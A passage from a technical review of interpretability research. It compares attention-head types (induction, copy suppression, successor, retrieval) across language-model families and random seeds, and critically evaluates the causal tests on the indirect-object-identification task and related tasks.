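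Word pairs can't express what some recurring heads do. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for heads whose removal harms a particular skill and found a few whose removal harms nearly everything. Without them, a model might repeat one sentence of its reasoning or return the same prime-number function for every programming question. These "universal heads" appear in all the Llama models tested and in two Qwen models, usually in the first or second layer. One of them, L0H31 in Llama-3.1 8B, attends overwhelmingly to the first token and may help later heads do the same.

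The universal heads also tend to have high index numbers within their layers. The order of heads in a layer is arbitrary, so we wouldn't expect this pattern across models trained separately. It might mean that some of these models inherited weights from one another, in which case they would count as fewer independent examples.

### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues studied head L10H7 of GPT-2 small in more detail than anyone has studied a successor or retrieval head. To test where it attends, they gave it a query that represents the prediction of a single token and compared its attention scores for every token in the vocabulary. For 96% of tokens, the predicted token got the highest score. To test what the head writes, they measured how attending to each token changes the logits. For 85% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most.

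They then measured how much of the head's behavior this account covers. They kept only the head's attention to the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and only the part of its output that lowers the logit of the attended token. Everything else they replaced with averages. Let $\bar D_{\text{kept}}$ be the average resulting change in the model's predictions (measured as KL divergence, a distance between probability distributions), and $\bar D_{\text{removed}}$ the change when they replace the head's whole direct effect on the output. Then

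$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%. Most of the effect that the account does not explain is therefore in the head's output.

No one has run a test of this kind on any other model. McDougall and colleagues applied the attention test to every head in GPT-2 Medium, and the two that stood out were among the three heads that most opposed the correct name in the "Mary and John" task. They also report weaker instances in Pythia, identified by behavior alone. Heads that suppress names in the "Mary and John" task also tend to suppress the repeated token on random sequences, where an induction head would promote it. They acknowledge that they do not understand the mechanism behind copy suppression in these models.

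GPT-2 may be a special case because it uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score possible output tokens. As a result, the model tends by default to predict the token it has just read, and a suppressing head could correct that. The strongest suppressing heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 small and in copies of GPT-2 retrained at Stanford, all of which use one matrix for both steps. Pythia uses two separate matrices and still shows some suppression, so the shared matrix can't be the whole explanation.

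Several later papers extend the finding less than they appear to. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) shows the same two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lowering the probability of a country named in the prompt, which is a new task in the same model. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) reports copy suppression in small networks that sort lists. The defining step in GPT-2 is responding to a prediction that another head has already made, but in these networks the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and doesn't receive its output. The weight-based survey finds heads that suppress what they read in five of the six models, but it doesn't show that a prediction triggers them.

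*Copying Before Suppression*, by Dahiya and Blondin (2026), provides the best causal evidence outside GPT-2. In three Pythia models they replaced each head's output with its average and selected the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for "Mary" over "John".

| Model | Head | Attention to the second "John" | Drop in the lead of "Mary" over "John", in logits | Accuracy without the head |
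|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | 0.93 | 2.66 | 78% |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 90% |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | 0.53 | 1.59 | 99% |

All three heads attend to the repeated name and lower its logit, and earlier in training other heads push the model toward that name. This fits copy suppression, but also heads that respond to the repetition itself. The Pythia heads also differ in effect from the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small. They help the model reach the right answer, whereas the GPT-2 small heads attend to "Mary", the correct name the model is about to predict, and work against it. Dahiya and Blondin also found a suppressing head in each of two retrained GPT-2 models, at a different index in each, and they do not claim that all these models share one mechanism.

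### The types compared

The table rates only the evidence that a type exists in different models. It includes first-token heads for comparison.

| Type | Families checked | Size range | Kind of test | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia, OLMo, Llama, Qwen, Gemma, InternLM2 and others | 13M to 20B | Attention and copying on repeated text; ablation in some models | Strong |
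| First-token | Pythia, OLMo, Llama | 160M to 8B | Attention | Strong for the pattern, weak for its function |
| Previous-token | GPT-2-style, Pythia, OLMo, Qwen | 124M to 7B | Attention; ablation in a few models | Strong, in fewer families |
| Retrieval | Llama, Mistral, Yi, Qwen, OLMo | 6B to 34B, plus mixtures of experts | Copying during generation; ablation | Strong, but the type overlaps with induction |
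| Successor | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama-2; Phi-2 for years only | 31M to 12B | Output weights; ablation in a few models | Good, with GPT-2 Large as an exception |
| Word-pair operations, such as country to capital | GPT-2, Phi-2, Pythia, Llama-3.1 | 1.5B to 70B | Output weights; ablation | Good for common operations, from one survey |
| Copy suppression | GPT-2, Pythia | 124M to 1B | Full analysis of one head; partial tests elsewhere | Thin outside GPT-2 |

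## Retraining the same model from different random seeds

Released models differ in many ways, including their training text, tokenizer, size, architecture and optimizer. If one of them lacks a head type or has it in a different layer, any of these differences could be the reason. Retraining a single model from several random seeds changes only the initial weights and, often, the order of the training data, so only chance can explain a difference between the finished models.

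If two copies of one model trained from different seeds have different numbers of induction heads, we have little reason to expect two model families to have the same number. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence about other families, because the copies share their data and architecture, and a head type that appears in all of them may depend on either. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each seed requires a full training run, and the largest model in the four main studies has 410 million parameters.

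### Same types, different numbers

The simplest case is a two-layer model without feed-forward networks, with eight heads per layer and about 3 million parameters. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trained this model four times on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They labeled a head as a previous-token or current-token head if it strongly and consistently attended to that token, and they identified induction heads using the same method as Elhage and colleagues.

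| Run | Current-token head | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L0H5 | L0H1, L0H4 | L1H6, L1H7 |
| 2 | L0H6 | L0H1 | L1H0 |
| 3 | L0H2 | L0H4 | L1H6 |
| 4 | L0H6 | L0H0, L0H3 | L1H1, L1H3 |

Every run produced all three types. The other 11 or 13 heads mostly help predict memorized combinations of three or four tokens, which Wang and colleagues call multigrams.

Some types recur at the same index, such as L1H6, but no more often than they would by chance. This happens four times across the six pairs of runs, which is the number expected if training assigned each type to random heads within its layer.

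Each run has as many previous-token heads as induction heads, which could mean that the two types form in pairs, but four runs are too few to tell. If each count were independently one or two with equal probability, the counts would still match in all four runs one time in 16. The heads' layers aren't evidence either way, because in a two-layer model the previous-token head has to be in the first layer and the induction head in the second.

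The number of induction heads affects how they specialize. In the first run, L1H6 contributes more than L1H7 to repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which are common in code. The second and third runs have only one induction head each, so this difference can't occur in them.

Wang and colleagues also compared how the heads developed. They estimated the complexity of each head by perturbing its weights slightly at random, keeping all other weights fixed, and measuring how much the loss rose. Let $v^*$ be the head's trained weights and $u^*$ all the others. The estimate is

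$$\hat\lambda_h = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\mathcal{L}(u^*, v)\big] - \mathcal{L}(u^*, v^*)\Big)$$

where the average runs over perturbed weights $v$ near $v^*$, with more weight on those that keep the loss low, and $n\beta$ is a constant, here 30. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, tend to score lower than heads that memorize many word combinations.

Computing this number throughout training gives each head a curve, and in the first run the curves formed groups that matched the head types. Groups fitted to the first run also sorted most heads in the other three runs by type, with exceptions including a previous-token head that was grouped with the current-token heads. Heads of the same type therefore tend to develop similarly as well as behave similarly, at least in a model this small.

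### Steady timing, shifting layers

Trott ran a similar check on larger models, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. He recorded the highest previous-token score of any head in the model at each of 16 checkpoints.

The timing varied very little between runs. Previous-token attention rose sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion training tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation. The larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The curves of same-size models trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes.

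Those correlations make the agreement look closer than it is. Any two curves that start near zero, rise once and then level off will correlate strongly. The checkpoints are also sparse around the rise, with none between steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that formed at steps 600 and 950 would appear to have formed together.

The layer in which the strongest previous-token heads formed was less predictable. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, it was layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott suggests that training may have more than one stable outcome. Since chance alone produced this small shift, a one-layer difference between two model families needs no special explanation. Trott also plotted the scores of individual heads in every seed of Pythia-14M but did not report how many previous-token heads each seed has.

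Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used Pythia to study a less familiar type of head, which helps a model choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word. In "She liked the marinated lamb", such a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated". In the main release of Pythia-14M, head L3H2 gave the clarifying word 76% of its attention on average. During training, L3H2 and its neighbor L3H1 attended more to that word as the model got better at separating the meanings. Removing the candidate heads made the model worse at separating them.

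Rivière and Trott also ran their analysis of training on all the random seeds of Pythia-14M. Even full agreement between seeds would be hard to interpret, because in their main sentences the clarifying word comes directly before the ambiguous one, where an ordinary previous-token head would attend to it too. When they moved the clarifying word or changed its part of speech, the heads in Pythia-14M were highly sensitive to both changes. The "disambiguation heads" in this model may therefore partly be previous-token heads.

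### Matching every head with its closest counterpart

A search for named types leaves out most of a model's heads. Bali and colleagues instead compared all of them, in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these are small models that combine:

- 2, 4 or 8 layers;
- 8 or 16 heads per layer;
- feed-forward networks or none;
- one of two optimizers, the procedures that update the weights during training.

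They trained each small configuration 50 times on 2 billion tokens of web text. They trained the other two configurations, GPT-2 small with each optimizer, five times each on 9 billion tokens. This makes 1,210 models in total.

Their stability score measures how well a head in one model, called the anchor, can be matched in the retrained copies. It takes four steps:

1. Run the anchor $m$ and a copy $n$ on the same prompt $p$. Take head $i$ from the anchor and head $j$ from the same layer of the copy, write their attention matrices as long vectors, and compute the cosine similarity:

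$$s_{ij}(p) = \frac{A_i^m(p)\cdot A_j^n(p)}{\lVert A_i^m(p)\rVert\,\lVert A_j^n(p)\rVert}$$

2. Average over 100 prompts to get $\bar s_{ij}^{(m,n)}$.
3. Keep the highest value among all the heads $j$ in that layer of the copy.
4. Average these best matches over all $N-1$ copies:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\max_j\, \bar s_{ij}^{(m,n)}$$

A score of 1 means that every copy has a head in the same layer with the same attention pattern.

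In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score is 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5 (counting from one), then rises again toward the end. All the models with eight or twelve layers have a similar dip, and their least stable layer lies at a relative depth (layer number divided by number of layers) between 0.4 and 0.8. The gap between the most and least stable layers is larger in deeper models.

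Bali and colleagues then allowed a head to match any head in any layer. The scores rose only slightly, and most heads still found their best match in the same layer. In the middle of the network, more of the best matches came from neighboring layers, which fits the one-layer shift in Pythia-14M.

### How much of the dip is real?

The third step raises the score even when the heads are unrelated, because it keeps only the best of several comparisons. If the similarity between unrelated heads were equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, the best of 8 candidates would average 0.89 and the best of 16 would average 0.94. As expected from this effect, Bali and colleagues found a somewhat smaller gap between the most and least stable layers in models with 16 heads per layer than in models with 8.

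Several heads in the anchor can also match the same head in a copy. If a layer has three previous-token heads in the anchor and only one in the copy, all three can score close to 1. The score therefore can't detect a change in the number of heads of a type, which is what changed between the two-layer models.

Shared attention to the first token also raises similarity, as in the earlier example of two heads that score 0.99 despite having no other attention in common. This effect probably matters more in later layers, because Xu found no first-token heads in the first two layers of any model tested.

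Another problem is that heads within one layer can resemble each other. Bali and colleagues compared each head with the others in its layer and found that heads in the early and late layers were the most alike, while those in the middle were the most distinct. The stability scores follow the same pattern, and similarity within layers may explain much of it. If all eight heads in a layer attend in nearly the same way, each will have a close match in any copy, even if training has no tendency to recreate particular heads. Two heads that spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens would score 1.0, although neither has learned to attend to particular tokens.

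Bali and colleagues report no baseline, such as the similarity between a head and a randomly chosen head from the same layer of a copy, so it is unclear how far above chance either 0.70 or 1.0 is. The dip shows that middle-layer heads are harder to match than early ones, but not that the first layer contains more reproducible functions.

Prompt length has a similar problem. Bali and colleagues cut the same 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but some decline follows from the arithmetic. Compare a head that always attends to the first token with one that spreads its attention evenly. Over $T$ tokens their similarity is

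$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1T}{T}}$$

The score is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50, although the two heads behave the same way at both lengths. Every head has to attend to the first token at the first position and can attend to only a few tokens at the next few positions, so short prompts make all heads look alike. The main experiments used prompts of roughly 15 to 80 tokens. Longer texts would probably give lower scores.

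### Weight decay and the size of the weights

Half of the configurations used the optimizer Adam, and half used AdamW, a version that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). AdamW clearly raised stability in the models with 8 or 12 layers and in all the models without feed-forward networks. The gains were small in shallow models with feed-forward networks. Error on new text, the usual measure of quality, was nearly the same with both optimizers, so training procedures that perform equally well can differ in how reproducible their heads are.

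For GPT-2 small, Bali and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW, so either the learning rate or weight decay could explain the difference in results. The smaller models used the same learning rate with both optimizers, so they are better evidence of the effect of weight decay.

Bali and colleagues tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Their correlations for two-layer models are uninformative because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1.

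Weight decay may raise the stability score by guiding different training runs toward the same heads, or only by spreading each head's attention over more tokens. Halving a head's query weights halves every attention score before the softmax, which makes its attention more diffuse. Two sharply focused heads with different targets have a similarity near zero, whereas two diffuse heads overlap even if their functions are unrelated. Smaller weights could therefore raise the stability score without making the heads' functions more alike. Comparing only heads with equally concentrated attention would help to distinguish the two explanations.

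### The residual stream and the importance of unstable heads

If individual heads vary between copies, something else has to keep the outputs similar. Bali and colleagues looked for it in the residual stream. They couldn't compare the vectors entry by entry, because two models can encode the same information along different directions. Instead, they computed how similar each prompt is to every other prompt within one model, did the same in the other model, and compared the two tables. With $K$ and $L$ as the tables after centering, the measure, called centered kernel alignment (CKA), is

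$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

The residual stream scored higher than the heads in every configuration, and the optimizer made little difference. But the two scores are on different scales, so a CKA of 0.9 and a best-match similarity of 0.7 don't show that the residual stream is more stable than the heads. That conclusion is still plausible, because several weak heads can together have the same effect as one strong head.

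*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds.

Bali and colleagues also claim that in deeper layers the unstable heads are the more important ones. If so, the heads a safety researcher would most want to understand would be among the least likely to recur. They removed each head of the anchor in turn, recorded how much the model's prediction error rose, and correlated this with stability within each layer. They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, with a negative trend overall. These results justify further tests but don't establish the claim. A layer with eight heads provides only eight data points, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 in size to pass the usual test of significance. Removing one head at a time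 also understates the importance of any head that others can replace.

### One retrieval task, six sets of heads

The six seeds of Xu's 51-million-parameter model show how much a learned solution can differ between training runs. The model has 8 layers of 16 heads. It was trained on simple children's stories mixed with the codeword-recall task already described, in which the text calls the codeword a secret code. All six copies learned the task. For each copy, Xu selected the heads whose participation ratio, which measures how much a head's output varies with content, had the widest range during training.

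| Seed | Selected heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | L0H3, L0H6, L0H14, L0H15 |
| 2 | L6H1, L6H10, L7H9, L7H15 |
| 3 | L6H2, L6H5, L6H6, L6H7, L7H13 |
| 4 | L5H10, L6H2, L6H4, L7H6, L7H13 |
| 5 | L5H5, L6H5, L6H11, L7H2, L7H4, L7H13 |
| 6 | L5H7, L5H14, L5H15, L7H0, L7H5 |

The heads are concentrated in the last three layers for five seeds and in the first for one. Xu notes that some of the five seeds share heads, such as L7H13, but the overlap is about what chance would produce. The number of shared heads, summed over all pairs of the five sets, is five, and random sets of the same sizes drawn from the 48 heads in those layers would average 5.2.

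The selection is less clear than it looks in the table. In the first seed, the four selected heads' participation ratios varied by about 20 to 23, far more than any other head's. In the second seed, the selected heads' ratios varied by 9 to 11, and Xu reports only that no first-layer head exceeded 11. The measure therefore doesn't clearly separate the selected heads in layers 6 and 7 from the first-layer heads in that seed.

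Ablation leads to a different conclusion about the second seed. Xu removed each seed's selected heads from that seed's model and from the other seed's model. The table shows accuracy on the secret-code task at step 4,000 for the first seed and step 2,000 for the second.

| Heads removed | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| The first seed's four heads, in layer 0 | 15.1% | 25.1% |
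| The second seed's four heads, in layers 6 and 7 | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 84.4% | 51.8% |
| Four other heads in layer 0 | 84.7% | Not reported |

The first seed's model can do this task largely without the attention heads in its late layers. At a later checkpoint, removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 lowered its accuracy only from 99.5% to 94.1%. In the second seed's model, removing the first seed's layer-0 heads did slightly more damage than removing the heads selected for the second seed.

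Xu concludes that both seeds use the same four first-layer heads and that the second also uses later ones. The table is missing the control this claim needs, so the drop could mean that the second seed loses accuracy whenever any four first-layer heads are removed. The claim is also unlikely because head indices are arbitrary. If the second seed did use exactly four of its 16 first-layer heads, the chance that they would be the same four is 1 in 1,820. More likely, many of its first-layer heads contribute to the task, or later heads depend on the first layer for general processing.

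The paper's overview of all six seeds describes removing another seed's heads as harmless, which contradicts the 27.5-point drop in the table. Detailed results are available for only these two seeds.

The task may explain why heads in such different layers can solve it. The codes come from a fixed list of 512 tokens, so a first-layer head can learn to recognize them without help from earlier layers. A head in layer 6 can also use context, such as the words "secret code is" before the code. Xu measured attention to the code only in the first seed, where the four heads gave it between 14% and 27% of their attention, so it is unknown whether the later heads in the other seeds do the same. If they do, the same type of head would appear six layers apart in two training runs of the same model.

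The difference might affect how well the model generalizes. On a harder version of the test, with longer gaps and distracting tokens, the second seed reached 66% and the first 33%. Xu attributes this to the second seed's broader circuit, but with only two models, any other difference between them could be the cause.

### Reconciling the results

Wang and colleagues found the same types in every copy, while Bali and colleagues found that many heads have no close match. Both can be right because they compared different sets of heads, and a few types can recur reliably even if many other heads vary from run to run. For example, if one of a layer's eight heads is an induction head that recurs perfectly, scoring 1, and the other seven score 0.66 on average, the layer averages 0.70.

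No one has checked whether this happens in the middle layers. Bali and colleagues did not label their heads by type, but they published the weights of all their models. Running the usual test on repeated random tokens would show how often each type appears among 50 copies and how much the number of heads of that type varies from copy to copy. Four copies give little evidence about rare failures. Even if half of all training runs produced no induction head, four runs in a row would all produce one about 6% of the time. The evidence for previous-token heads is stronger, because the pattern appeared in all 36 Pythia runs.

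The results so far fit weak universality better than strong universality, in the terms Chughtai and colleagues introduced. Training reliably produces previous-token and induction heads, but which heads take these roles, and how many do, varies with the seed. The layer can also vary, by one in Pythia-14M and perhaps by much more in Xu's retrieval task. This matters when comparing released models, because the difference between three induction heads in OLMo 1B and four in OLMoE, for example, may be no larger than the difference between two copies of either model trained from different seeds.

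The conclusion covers only a few head types. None of these studies tracked successor or retrieval heads across seeds. The closest evidence for copy suppression comes from the two retrained GPT-2 models that Dahiya and Blondin examined.

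## Causal tests: whether the same heads do the same work in different models

Two models can have the same type of head and use it for different purposes. To test for this, researchers remove or alter heads while the models perform the same task, and compare the effects. Most of these comparisons use indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The results agree well within a model family and much less well across families, although some of the disagreement comes from the tests themselves.

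### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small solves the task. Their measure is the logit difference, the lead of the right name over the wrong one:

$$\text{LD} = \ell(\text{Mary}) - \ell(\text{John})$$

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Over 100,000 prompts, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and that name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's. The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. It uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven roles.

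| Role | Where it acts | Where it attends | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The token after the first "John" | The first "John" | Records that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | The second "John" | The token after the first "John" | Gives the same signal by another route |
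| S-inhibition | The last token | The second "John" | Steers the name-movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | The last token | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | The last token | The names | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name-mover | The last token | "Mary" | Copies "Mary", but only if the name-movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt but swapped in one head's output from a prompt with three unrelated names. The swapped output could reach only a chosen target, such as the final logits or the name-movers' queries, and could not pass through other attention heads on the way. If the logit difference dropped, the head affected that target directly. They started at the logits and worked backward.

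Wang and colleagues then checked each role separately. The three name-movers gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. When they simulated a name-mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The two negative name-movers, L10H7 and L11H10, are the copy-suppression heads that McDougall and colleagues later studied.

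The circuit found in GPT-2 small failed the hardest tests of whether it was complete, so a mechanism that seems to be extra in another model may also exist in GPT-2 small.

### The same roles in GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and found all the main components again, but with one role changed. The negative name-movers in GPT-2 small work against the correct answer, whereas head L19H1 in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second "John" and lowers its logit, and it contributes more to the correct answer than any other head. McDougall and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 medium that oppose the correct name, so the model may contain both kinds of head.

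Merullo and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 medium uses the heads for a second task. The prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them. The model always answered with one of the three colors but was right only 49.6% of the time.

If the most important 2% of heads are counted at each step, the IOI circuit has 29 heads, the color-task circuit has 28, and they share 25. Two random sets of those sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two. Only IOI uses the negative name-mover head and three of the S-inhibition heads. Only the color task uses three heads that pass along which object the question is about. Blocking the attention of these three color-task heads to the question lowered accuracy to 35%, close to chance, while doing the same to random heads left it at 49.9%.

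Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four heads so that the idle part of the circuit behaved as it does in IOI. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This is good evidence that heads keep their roles across tasks, but the experiment covers only one model. The result makes recurrence in other models more plausible, because training should be more likely to produce a head that serves many tasks than one that serves a single sentence pattern.

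### One algorithm across the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the IOI circuit in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They first traced it in Pythia-160M, where induction heads detect the repeated name and S-inhibition heads pass this information to name-mover heads, which copy the other name. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of "John" directly, without input from the S-inhibition heads.

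For each step they measured how much of the relevant effect the named heads account for. For the S-inhibition heads, for example:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{drop in LD from ablating the S-inhibition heads' input to the name-movers}}{\text{drop in LD from ablating all earlier heads' input to the name-movers}}$$

The name-movers and copy-suppression heads scored above 70% for their effect on the output, and the other steps generally scored above 50%. The scores stayed high in the larger models and held steady even when individual heads left the circuit during training and others replaced them. The one difference between the circuits was that Pythia-160M lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models.

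Copy-suppression heads help in Pythia, as head L19H1 does in GPT-2 medium. Tigges and colleagues explain that the model already strongly predicts both names when the copy-suppression heads act, and that these heads weaken the prediction of the name that has occurred more often. The same response to repetition can therefore help one model and hurt another, depending on what earlier heads have predicted.

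These results support a shared algorithm, but the evidence is limited in two ways. The study counted a head only if removing it hurt performance and it passed a test for a known role. Any unknown mechanism would therefore appear only in the part of the effect that the named heads don't explain, which is sometimes close to half. All Pythia models were also trained on the same data, so the shared algorithm may not extend to other model families.

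Tigges and colleagues also report that larger models have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.72 for IOI and for subject-verb agreement, 0.6 for choosing "he" or "she", and 0.9 for the greater-than task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Only the greater-than result is strong evidence of growth, because Pythia has just six sizes in the range they studied, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The figures are also averages that include early checkpoints, when the models could not yet do the tasks.

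### Three families, three results for IOI

Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on 500 IOI prompts, using the screen-and-ablate procedure described earlier. All three models gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Xu removed each group of heads. Where Xu also removed ten random sets of heads from the same layers, the brackets show the mean and standard deviation of the resulting changes.

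| Group removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Top five name-mover candidates | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| Top five S-inhibition candidates | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Xu concludes that a different head type is the main cause in each model: previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name-movers in OLMoE. The best evidence for this is that removing previous-token heads, which are easy to identify and occur in all three models, ruins IOI performance in Pythia but improves it in the other two. The same removal leaves Pythia's accuracy on the greater-than task unchanged, so the damage is not general.

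It's unclear what the previous-token heads do for IOI in Pythia. In GPT-2 small they feed the induction heads, but removing Pythia's three strongest induction heads lowers performance by only one point. Pythia's previous-token heads may feed weaker induction heads that fell below Xu's threshold, or act through a path that isn't in the GPT-2 circuit.

The contrast between OLMo and OLMoE depends on how Xu measured success. OLMoE's accuracy is low because it often predicts a word such as "the" instead of either name. A group of heads can therefore change accuracy by making names more or less likely in general, without affecting which name the model prefers. The logit difference isolates that preference, and removing OLMoE's S-inhibition candidates lowers it from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads thus seem to matter in both models, which look more alike by logit difference than by accuracy.

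Xu's name-mover result for Pythia conflicts with that of Tigges and colleagues, whose range of model sizes includes Pythia 1B. They found that name-movers were central, while Xu classifies them as heads with the right attention pattern but no causal role. The selection methods probably explain much of this difference. Tigges and colleagues counted a head only if it affected the answer, whereas Xu's name-mover score can select heads that barely attend to either name. Xu's top candidate in Pythia 1B, L13H1, is mainly a first-token head by Xu's own classification.

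The screens can also miss heads that matter. Dahiya and Blondin found that removing L11H0 damaged IOI the most in Pythia 1B, but this head is in none of the four groups Xu removed from the same model.

Xu tested a single training run of each model, so the differences could also come from the random seed. Small models can vary greatly even in whether they learn the task. Xu reports that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts. For GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Xu probably used the GPT-2-style model from the companion paper, which has the same architecture as OpenAI's model but different training.

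### When backup heads hide a role

Ablation shows what a model loses after its other heads have responded. Suppose a head contributes $d$ to the logit difference, and later heads add $r$ when it is gone. The measured effect is

$$\Delta = d - r$$

If $r$ is close to $d$, an important head will look unimportant. The backup name-movers in GPT-2 small cause this problem. The risk is greatest when researchers remove only some of the heads that can perform the same function and the others are in later layers. It is smallest for heads in the last layer, because no attention heads come after them. Path patching to the logits avoids the problem because it prevents other attention heads from responding.

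Backup may explain part of Xu's result for Pythia 1B. Removing the name-mover candidates raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing the S-inhibition candidates lowered it by 33. If these effects simply added, removing both groups would lower accuracy by 26 points. When Xu removed both, accuracy fell by 53 points and the logit difference dropped from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name had the higher logit. Accuracy effects don't have to add up, so the larger drop doesn't prove that one group was compensating for the other, but it is hard to explain if the name-mover candidates do nothing.

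Xu interprets the joint removal as evidence of two redundant routes to the answer, one through the early previous-token heads and one through these later heads. The separate removals fit better with successive steps of one circuit, in which the later heads use information that the early ones provide. If the routes were redundant, either could stand in for the other, but removing only the early heads causes an 82-point drop and removing only the later ones causes a 53-point drop.

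### Other tasks

Xu ran the same comparison on three more tasks. On the greater-than task, the models were right 99.6% of the time. On the succession task, which involves continuing series such as days and numbers, their accuracy was 76% to 81%. On the variable-binding task, the prompt states where two people live and asks about one of them. Accuracy was 49% for Pythia, 79% for OLMo and 91% for OLMoE. For each task, Xu chose five heads with the attention pattern the task seemed to need and compared them with the previous-token group.

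| Task and group removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than: task-specific heads | −69 | −1 | −5 |
| Greater-than: previous-token heads | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Succession: task-specific heads | −38 | −81 | −2 |
| Succession: previous-token heads | −28 | – | −58 |
| Variable binding: task-specific heads | +37 | −27 | −9 |
| Variable binding: previous-token heads | −6 | −32 | −38 |

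The greater-than results differ clearly between models. In Pythia, five heads that attend to the starting year account for most of the model's performance on the task, and removing random heads from the same layers has no effect. Removing the corresponding heads in OLMo barely changes accuracy, although it cuts the margin between valid and invalid years by about 2 logits.

The succession results provide little evidence about successor heads. Xu chose heads by how much the last token attends to itself, whereas Gould and colleagues identify successor heads by their outputs. In Pythia, Xu's criterion selected L3H5, which gives 91% of its attention to the preceding token and is the sharpest previous-token head in the model. In OLMo, all five chosen heads are in the first layer, where removing even five random heads lowers the score by 57.5 points on average. Models seem to need much of their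 first layer just to process the input.

In variable binding, removing the five chosen heads in Pythia raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, which shows that heads can interfere with a task. Four of the five are first-token heads. When Xu excluded first-token heads and chose five others, removing those lowered accuracy by 16 points. Excluding first-token heads failed in OLMo, where all five chosen heads are of this type but three of them individually help with the task. First-token heads can therefore be useful in one model and interfere in another.

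Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models build complex tasks on previous-token heads, because these heads have the largest effect in OLMoE on three of the four tasks. The evidence from one of the three, the greater-than task, is weak because the lead is 1.4 points, or seven prompts out of 500, and the order reverses when the effect is measured by logit margin. On another, variable binding, previous-token heads also have the largest effect in OLMo, which is not a mixture of experts. Xu describes the idea as a starting hypothesis and suggests testing it on other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral.

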